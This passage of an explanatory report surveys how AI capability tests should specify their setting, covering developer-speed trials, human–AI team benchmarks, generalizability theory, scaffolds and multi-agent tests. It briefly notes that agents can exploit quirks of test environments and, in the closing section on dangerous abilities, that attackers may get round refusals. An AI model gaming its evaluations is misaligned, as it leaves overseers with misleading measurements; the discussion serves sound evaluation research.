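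METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. The ten developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, these results suggest a speedup but do not rule out no effect.

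They are also unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has three tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and a fourth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total by about half, from 35 hours to 17. But if the developer keeps the fourth task out of the trial, the researchers will measure no benefit. This resembles range restriction in studies of hired workers, because the missing cases are the ones that would show the difference most clearly.

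METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than the raw figures indicate, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. It had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made the selection worse. Tasks were also hard to time because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was busy. Developers' refusal to work without AI is not good evidence of a large speedup either. They may like a tool because it makes work more pleasant, and METR's first trial showed that developers' estimates of the time they save can be badly wrong.

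### A low score alone can hide a useful partner

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows the opposite pattern from the medical trial. It is a programming benchmark whose tasks have vague requirements, diagrams or poorly documented old code. The best AI model tested alone solved 0.67% of them. Forty-five students and recent graduates each did two tasks without AI and two with it, in random order. They solved 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 of 90 with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant.

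| Task | AI alone | People without AI | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant medical condition | 94.9% | about 47% | under 34.5% |
| Choosing what to do about it | 56.3% | about 43% | under 44.2% |
| CentaurEval's programming tasks | 0.67% | 18.89% | 31.11% |

So an AI model that was almost useless alone helped people, while models that were excellent alone did not. The benefit in CentaurEval was largest on hard tasks, where people's success rate rose from 6.7% (two tasks out of 30) to 23.3% (seven out of 30). Those counts are small, but the overall improvement is unlikely to be luck. About half of the participants said they had switched to a fundamentally different approach that the AI suggested, so it helped with more than writing code.

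Luo and colleagues tested possible tasks in advance and kept only those on which AI models nearly always failed, so the near-zero score for AI alone doesn't show how well AI programs in general. The models also date from July 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may solve many of these tasks alone. The benchmark is stronger evidence that people can supply what a model lacks than that most programming requires their help.

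### When combinations do worse than their best member

CentaurEval's human–AI pairs beat both people alone and AI alone, but this is not the usual result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to outperform both when the person was better alone, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better alone. They also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

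A simple calculation shows how this result can arise. Suppose an AI system answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right 63% of the time, and they disagree 34% of the time. If the person settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair will be right 63 + 17 = 80% of the time, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. If the person always knew who was right when they disagreed, the pair would reach 97%. The pair's success therefore depends heavily on how well the person judges when to trust the AI, which the AI's score alone does not measure.

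The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most used much less capable AI than today's. Some later research with doctors still fits the pattern. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In the medical trial with members of the public, people with AI did worse at naming conditions than both the AI alone and people without AI.

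In 2025, Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann tried to measure people's skill with AI. Their statistical model is similar to the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it gives each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Suppose two people each solve half of a set of problems alone. If one solves 80% with an AI and the other solves 60% with the same AI, the person who solves 80% has the higher ability for working with AI.

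Riedl and Weidmann applied this to data from 667 people and found that the two abilities were distinct. People who were better at considering another's point of view did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. One plausible reason is that they noticed what information the AI lacked and provided it, which many participants in the medical trial failed to do. This is only a correlation, so it does not show that teaching people to take another's point of view would improve their results.

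Skill at working with AI could still be an ability that people carry between settings. Researchers could check by giving the same people several models and several kinds of work, similar to changing people's partners in tests of collective intelligence.

### Will better models or more practice close the gap?

Bean's trial ran from August to October 2024, and AI has improved a lot since then. Someone who believes in general ability can reasonably expect a more capable model to also be better at asking questions and explaining its answers. Microsoft's tests support the expectation about asking questions. With the same simple instructions, GPT-4o, one of the models in Bean's trial, diagnosed 49.3% of the difficult cases, while the newer o3 diagnosed 78.6%. A model that asks the right questions should miss less information at the start of a conversation.

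Other tests of newer models are less clear. One evaluation found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions, told people to wait a day or two in more than half of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated part of this test with five newer models. They averaged 63.6% accuracy with exam-style instructions and 70.1% with messages like those a patient might write. So an artificial test format can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

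*PSEBench* (2026), a test of how AI models handle reports of safety incidents in healthcare, found that even leading models such as GPT-5.5 gave accurate verdicts but were inconsistent when they had to interact. Some open models gave correct verdicts about 75–89% of the time, yet one of them noticed missing information only 36.5% of the time. The test uses written reports, not patients, but it suggests that models that answer accurately are not always as good at asking questions.

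Practice may also help. All of CentaurEval's participants used AI coding tools regularly, and METR's returning developers went from a slowdown to an apparent speedup. But those developers' tools had improved by then and their choice of tasks had changed, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from practice.

The gap in the medical trial will probably shrink, because developers can address both main causes by training models to ask for missing details and to give one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. Exam scores will be a poor way to track this, since the 2024 models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time. Papers from the summer of 2026, such as *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), still use the 2024 data for the size of the gap.

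Repeating the trial with a 2024 model and a current one would show whether better models are enough. Suppose the current model mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations. If 85% of its users then listed one, most of the original failure came from the old models. If only 40% did, the remaining problem would be how people choose between suggestions or whether they believe them. Giving a random half of the users some practice first would separate the effect of experience from the effect of the model. With twenty models instead of three, researchers could check whether the models that do best alone also help people most.

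A fair control group would be harder to find now than in 2024. Search engines increasingly put AI-written answers above their ordinary results, so people who look something up online may be using AI too.

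## How to design capability tests that specify their setting

Exam questions failed to predict the results of the medical trial because they supported a claim about a model's diagnoses, while the trial supported a claim about the decisions people make with its help.

Under most proposals for better AI tests, testers state the claim that a score has to support and list what the setting contains. They then choose which parts of the setting to hold constant and what to compare the AI system with, and report the results for each setting separately.

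### Start with the claim

In AI Now Institute's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models*, Sarah Myers West compares testing AI to testing drugs. Researchers test a drug as a treatment for a specific illness, at a specific dose, in a certain type of patient, rather than judging it safe in general. Myers West thinks the AI industry relies too heavily on general benchmarks and should test the technology in the ways people use it.

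*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how an organisation can work out what to test. Its example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants an AI tool to help it hire controllers, whose work is safety-critical. The tool ranks applicants, and hiring staff can ask a chatbot about them. The claim that "the tool is good at assessing people" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that staff who use the tool choose better controllers than they do now, without taking longer.

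Holmes and colleagues call their method context specification. Evaluators interview the people who will use the tool, manage it or live with its consequences, and turn each concern into something measurable. If a manager asks whether the tool creates extra work, for example, the operator could measure productivity in hours per shortlist. The evaluators also write down how the tool might influence decisions, such as that busy staff may look only at the top few names. A test of the ranking alone would not show whether staff notice a good applicant in fifteenth place.

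The rail operator is an illustration, and Holmes and colleagues give no evidence that organisations make better decisions after following these steps. The method also cannot settle conflicts between priorities. For example, managers may want speed, while frontline staff worry about being blamed for the tool's mistakes. As Curry would expect, someone has to choose the standard of success. Once they have, whether the tool meets it is a question of fact.

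### What to hold constant and what to vary

A sensible rule is to hold constant whatever will stay the same in use, and to vary whatever will change. The rail operator might decide as follows:

| Part of the setting | At the rail operator | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Hiring staff, some new and some experienced | Vary |
| Tools | One version of the ranking tool and chatbot | Hold constant |
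| Partners | Managers who interview the shortlisted applicants | Vary |
| Task materials | Applications from 20 regions | Vary |
| Standard of success | Recruits' results in training, and hours per shortlist | Hold constant |

A researcher who wants to know how well the underlying model judges applicants, regardless of the product it is in, would have to vary the software too.

Test designers can easily overlook how users give instructions. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment with 15 leading models on six kinds of task. Average performance fell by about 39% when the instructions arrived over several messages instead of all at once. People often explain what they want bit by bit, so a test that gives complete instructions at the start may overestimate how well a model will perform for them.

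The standard of success may also need to include effects on the user. Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, imagine a user who tells an AI system about a conflict with another person. The system's reply is sympathetic and has no factual errors, but it leaves the user more certain of a one-sided view. Economides and colleagues define the quality they want to measure and suggest methods, but do not offer a finished test.

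### Splitting a score into its parts

Testers can use generalizability theory to work out how many settings and tasks they need. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in a 1972 book. It treats each score as a sum of parts, which the two children from the first example can illustrate. Child A scored 90% on the written test and 40% at the market stall, while child B scored 50% and 85%. The average of the four scores is 66.25, and A's 90% breaks down like this:

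90 = 66.25 (overall average) − 1.25 (A is slightly below average) + 3.75 (scores on the written test are slightly higher) + 21.25 (A does especially well on the written test)

The last part is the interaction between the agent and the setting. It is much larger than the difference between the children's averages, so their ranks reverse.

With more agents, settings and tasks, researchers can estimate how much each part varies. Suppose a group of AI agents has these variances:

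- **Agent: 4.** Some agents do better everywhere.
- **Agent by setting: 6.** Some agents do especially well in certain settings.
- **Agent by task: 2.** Some agents do especially well on certain tasks, whatever the setting.
- **Residual: 8.** This covers luck, and agents that do well on one task in one setting only.

Some tasks and settings are harder than others for everyone. This does not affect the ranking if every agent faces the same ones, but it does affect claims about absolute scores, such as that an agent succeeds at least 80% of the time.

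The reliability of the ranking is the share of the variance in agents' average scores that comes from lasting differences between them. If each agent attempts *t* tasks in each of *s* settings, then:

reliability = 4 ÷ (4 + 6/*s* + 2/*t* + 8/(*s* × *t*))

| Settings | Tasks | Attempts per agent | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4 ÷ 10.10 = 0.40 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4 ÷ 10.00 = 0.40 |
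| 6 | 10 | 60 | 4 ÷ 5.33 = 0.75 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 4 ÷ 5.03 = 0.79 |

Adding tasks cannot make up for having too few settings. A million tasks in one setting rank the agents no better than a hundred do, because the term containing the 6 in the formula shrinks only when *s* grows. Ten tasks in each of six settings rank them much better, with only 60 attempts.

Reliability also determines how often a test ranks two agents correctly. If scores are normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen agents is also the better one across settings about 72% of the time when reliability is 0.40, and about 85% of the time when it is 0.79.

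*AI Cartography* (2026) points out that what counts as error depends on the decision. Suppose a company will use the agents only in the setting where it tested them. The agent-by-setting variance is then part of what the company wants to measure, so the reliability of the 100-task test for choosing an agent for that setting is (4 + 6) ÷ 10.10, or 0.99. The same scores are still poor for choosing an agent for settings in general.

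Someone who believes in general ability might expect an agent variance of 12 and an agent-by-setting variance of 1. In that case, 100 tasks in one setting would have a reliability of 0.92, and testing in more settings would hardly be worth the effort.

The calculation assumes that the tested settings are a fair sample of those the claim covers. A company would not learn much from tests in six similar offices about how an agent will do in a warehouse. Averaging also gives each setting equal weight, which is a choice, as it was with the two children. Testers should therefore publish the score for each setting so that readers can apply their own weights.

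### What real leaderboards show

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied generalizability theory to 22 benchmarks for AI agents, treating the scaffold as the setting. On nine of them, it compared rankings of complete systems (a model with a particular scaffold) with rankings of the models themselves. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems but 0.15 to 0.84 for models. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, adding infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

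These results help answer the objection that agent benchmarks measure the model and its scaffold together. This can badly mislead someone comparing models, though it does no harm to someone buying the complete system. The remedy is to run every model in several scaffolds.

A smaller experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in all four scaffolds supplied with a customer-service benchmark. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another and came last in a third. Each model attempted only 15 tasks per scaffold, once each, so some of these changes in ranking are probably luck.

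The figures from Hardy and colleagues are also uncertain, because each of the nine benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds. They estimated the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of models on Online-Mind2Web at 0.15, but the true value could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58. The combined safety score for several models in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), based on four scaffolds and four benchmarks, is similarly uncertain. The score's estimated reliability was 0.25, with a range from 0 to 0.88. A company could not justify releasing a model on the basis of such a score, even though the score might turn out to be quite reliable.

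Testing in more settings need not cost more, because testers can use fewer tasks in each one. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of the model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine benchmarks in full costs over $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each would cost about $8,100 and still give a reliability of about 0.71.

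Their method also predicted results on other benchmarks. They estimated each model's general level from the nine benchmarks and compared it with the model's rank on four others. The agreement averaged 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of benchmark scores. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, but the improvement appeared in all four. This is some evidence that models have abilities that carry over between settings, and that a good design can separate these abilities from advantages specific to one benchmark.

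### AI alone, person alone, or both?

If people will use the system, the test has to include them. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call for more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system do a task together. The testers specify who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result.

Their project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, expresses the result as *Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*), where *Y* is performance, *K* is the computing budget and *L* is the minutes of human time. Setting *K* to zero gives the score for the person alone, and setting *L* to zero gives the score for the AI alone. Invented results for two models show why all of these are useful:

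| | No human time | 30 minutes of human time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 40% |
| Model 1 | 60% | 70% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 80% |

A company with no staff to spare should choose Model 1, which does better alone, and one that can spend half an hour of staff time on each task should choose Model 2, which does better when working with a person. Without the AI-alone condition, the testers could not have told whether the person was helping or hindering the AI.

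Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real problems from open-source software projects, to be solved under four conditions. Developers would work alone, the AI would work alone, the two would work together at the same time, or they would take turns. The researchers would record how often developers were right to accept or overrule the AI's suggestions. They would also test the developers without AI before and after the session, since a tool might improve people's work while they use it but weaken the skills they need when it is unavailable.

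Both proposals also have a social aim. Their supporters think benchmarks that pit AI against people encourage developers to replace workers, and that team tests would encourage developers to help workers instead. But team tests can also support automation. The blog post *Cyborg evals* proposes forecasting full automation by tracking the performance gap between a model alone and the same model with a person, and a developer could use that gap to decide what to automate next. Team tests are therefore easier to justify as accurate measurement than as a way to influence what developers build.

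The most common objection to such tests is their cost. By the usual formula, researners need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60%, if each person does one task. Comparing a group that uses AI with one that works without it in each of six settings would therefore take about 4,600 people.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose three tiers of tests. Developers would use cheap tests of the AI alone for basic screening, test with substitutes for real users during design, and reserve real participants mainly for systems close to release. This is a reasonable way to save money, as long as the first tier does not eliminate systems that would work well with people. In CentaurEval, an AI model that failed nearly every task alone still helped people do better.

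Human studies are also harder to reproduce, because people differ in skill, motivation and experience with AI. Random assignment stops these differences from systematically favouring one group. Kulveit and colleagues think the most important difference to measure is how good participants already are at working with AI.

Generalizability theory can treat people, like settings, as a source of variation. If results differ a lot from person to person, 100 people doing one task each provide more information than 10 people doing 10 tasks each. Researchers who want to repeat the study can then see how many people they need.

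### Can simulated users replace people?

Simulated users would solve much of the cost problem, but in the medical trial they did much better than real people. Kulveit and colleagues add that simulated users probably underrepresent tiredness, emotion, common biases and the variety of real users, and recommend them only for early screening. Haupt and Brynjolfsson note on their project page that researchers do not yet have widely trusted simulations of people.

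For ImpactBench, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested ten leading models in 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults, far more than they could have held with real people. The models behaved as desired in 68.7% of the tests for helpful behaviour, such as guiding a student towards an answer, but avoided the unwanted behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harm.

The judge was another AI model, and most experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. So the judge identifies these behaviours fairly well, but their agreement is not evidence that real teenagers would talk to the models in the same way, or that the behaviours would affect teenagers as the benchmark assumes.

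Testers can check a simulation by running a small part of the test with real people. If real and simulated users rank the models in the same order, the simulation may be good enough to compare similar models, even if its scores are too high. Xuan and colleagues also recommend checking whether the conclusions change with a different simulated user or judge. If they do, the models may simply have suited one simulator.

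### Scoring more than the final result

Suppose two AI agents each have to book a train ticket. One books the right ticket at once. The other buys the wrong one, notices the mistake, pays a cancellation fee and buys the right one. A benchmark that checks only the final result gives them the same score, even though the second agent wasted money and showed that it can recover from a mistake.

Xuan and colleagues want interactive tests to score the whole sequence of actions and responses. They define a test as interactive only if what an agent does affects what it faces next, so a conversation in which the tester asks the same questions whatever the AI replies does not count. They recommend separate scores for the result, the process and the risks an agent takes. They found that many benchmarks record every step but score mainly the final result.

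Researchers can test how well an agent recovers by deliberately introducing problems, such as a tool that stops working or a colleague who gives bad advice. Other teams can repeat such a test only if the researchers report where the agent started, what it was allowed to do, when the test stopped and whether the environment was reset between attempts.

A judge who scores the process might mark an agent down for using an unusual but better method, because the judge expects it to work like a person. Agents can also learn the quirks of a test environment and exploit them, so testers should keep some environments private. Scoring the process is worth the effort only when the claim is about the process. If a computer can check a proof completely, for example, a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't need a score for how the agent found the proof.

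### Tests with other agents

AI agents increasingly work with other agents, so partners can be part of the setting too. In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou and Zhu (2023) had AI models act out social situations, such as a negotiation, in which each character has private goals. People or an AI judge then rate seven things, listed in *SOTOPIA-π* (2024): believability, the characters' relationship, knowledge gained, secrets kept, social rules, material benefits and success at the character's own goals.

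The overall score is the average of the seven, which implicitly weights them equally. An agent that gets a low price by insulting the seller does well on material benefits and badly on the relationship, but the relationship matters more if the two will meet again. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) extended the test to a series of meetings. Models with simple memory got worse at achieving their goals over the series, while people continued to do well, so a single meeting would have overstated those models' ability.

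*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests cooperation on 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents each add a different feature to the same program. The features are compatible, but they often affect the same parts of the code. The agents work on separate computers and can send each other messages. They succeed only if their changes fit together and both features pass their tests.

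For comparison, the researchers also gave both features to a single agent. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent working alone. The paired agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises and misjudged what their partners were doing.

This comparison alone does not prove that coordination was the problem, since an agent in a pair might have failed at its own feature. A later summary of the work, on the website of the Munich research centre MCML, reports that the best models often failed together on tasks where each could build its own feature alone. Testing each model alone is a good control because it separates programming skill from skill at working with a partner.

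The results were soon out of date. In September 2026, *Relic* (2026) reported success on 79.1% of CooperBench's usable tasks with a new way of organising two agents. The models had also changed, so the organisation does not account for the whole improvement. But on 47 tasks with the same model throughout, one agent succeeded 26 times, an ordinary pair 13 times and a *Relic* pair 28 times. Better organisation more than doubled the pair's success rate, but the *Relic* pair did not do meaningfully better than one agent.

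The number of partners also affects performance. *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning in simulated physical environments, found that the average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. The strongest models held up fairly well, but a small open model, InternVL3.5-8B, fell from 16.9% to 7.7%. Testers who want to make claims about teamwork in general should therefore vary the size of the team as well as the partners.

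A score from any of these tests should come with the date and the exact versions of the model and scaffold. A test can remain useful after its results are out of date if other researchers can run it again. Some designs limit how long a test stays useful. CentaurEval's tasks, for example, will no longer require a person once models can solve them alone, although repeating the test would still show when that happened.

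### When an isolated test is the right one

Testing an AI system alone is right when the system will work alone or when the claim is about one component. Suppose researchers want to know whether a change in training improved a model. They should run the old and new versions on the same tasks with the same scaffold. Adding people would make the comparison slower and noisier, and the researchers might not know whether the new model or the participants caused an improvement.

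Tests of single answers suit tasks like translating a sentence or sorting documents into categories, where the question contains everything the model needs and the model's answer is the finished product. Kulveit and colleagues accept that self-driving cars need thorough tests of the car alone, even though the cars share the road with human drivers.

Isolated tests also help explain failures in larger tests. In the medical trial, the researchers could show that information was lost between the model and the user only because they had also tested the models alone.

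Even an isolated test has a setting, which includes the instructions, the time limit and the scaffold. A fair comparison of models not yet built into products would test each model with the same few scaffolds, perhaps including one that its developer recommends. If the ranking changes between scaffolds, testers should report each result instead of choosing one.

| Question | Suitable test | Main weakness |
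|---|---|---|
| Did a change in training help? | The old and new models alone, in the same scaffold | The change may help only in that scaffold. |
| Which model is better across many uses? | Several kinds of task in several scaffolds | Someone has to choose and weight them. |
| Should a company adopt this system? | The company's own staff, with and without it | It is slow, and the result may not apply elsewhere. |
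| Can agents work together? | One agent alone, and teams of different sizes | A better way to organise the team may change the answer. |

### Why one failure does not rule out a dangerous ability

If a model succeeds in one setting, it has the ability in at least that setting. A failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it might succeed in a different setting. The same model had 13 successes in CooperBench's ordinary pairs and 28 in *Relic*, so it would have been a mistake to conclude from the 13 alone that the model was bad at working with a copy of itself.

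Such a mistake means a missed opportunity when the ability is useful, but when it is dangerous, such as helping to break into computer systems, the mistake could mean releasing a model that can do serious harm. Averages are the wrong summary for dangerous abilities. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time in one setting and never in five others averages 10%, but an attacker can choose the setting where it succeeds. Testers need to find the best result that a capable attacker could get with good tools, plenty of time and several scaffolds. They also should not treat a refusal as inability, because an attacker may find a way around it.

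Even within one setting, repeated failures may be weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all of 50 attempts about 61% of the time. An attacker who can try 300 times using the same model has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The number of attempts in a test should therefore depend on how many an attacker could make.

Tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability in every possible setting. Testers can only claim that the ability did not appear in the settings they tried, with a certain amount of effort, by a certain date. They may need to repeat the tests after a model's release, because a better scaffold can make an old model more capable.

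Many dangers involve a person who uses AI to do harm. Kulveit and colleagues point out that tests for misuse, such as using AI to help design a biological weapon, already test a person together with an AI system. Testers want to measure uplift, or how much better the person does with the system than without it, as the researchers did in the medical trial.

Kulveit and colleagues think that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate these risks. It could, because a person can supply practical skills and judgment that the model lacks. But testing the AI alone can also overestimate what people will achieve with it, as it did in the medical trial. Testers should therefore measure how people perform with the model, as well as how it performs alone.

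The results depend heavily on who takes part. Even if inexperienced volunteers gain little from a model in one afternoon, a determined group with expert members and months to practise might gain a lot. Testers should include people with different levels of skill and give some of them time to learn to use the model. They also cannot let participants build a real weapon, so they have to use a harmless substitute task and justify assuming that skill at it would carry over to the real task.
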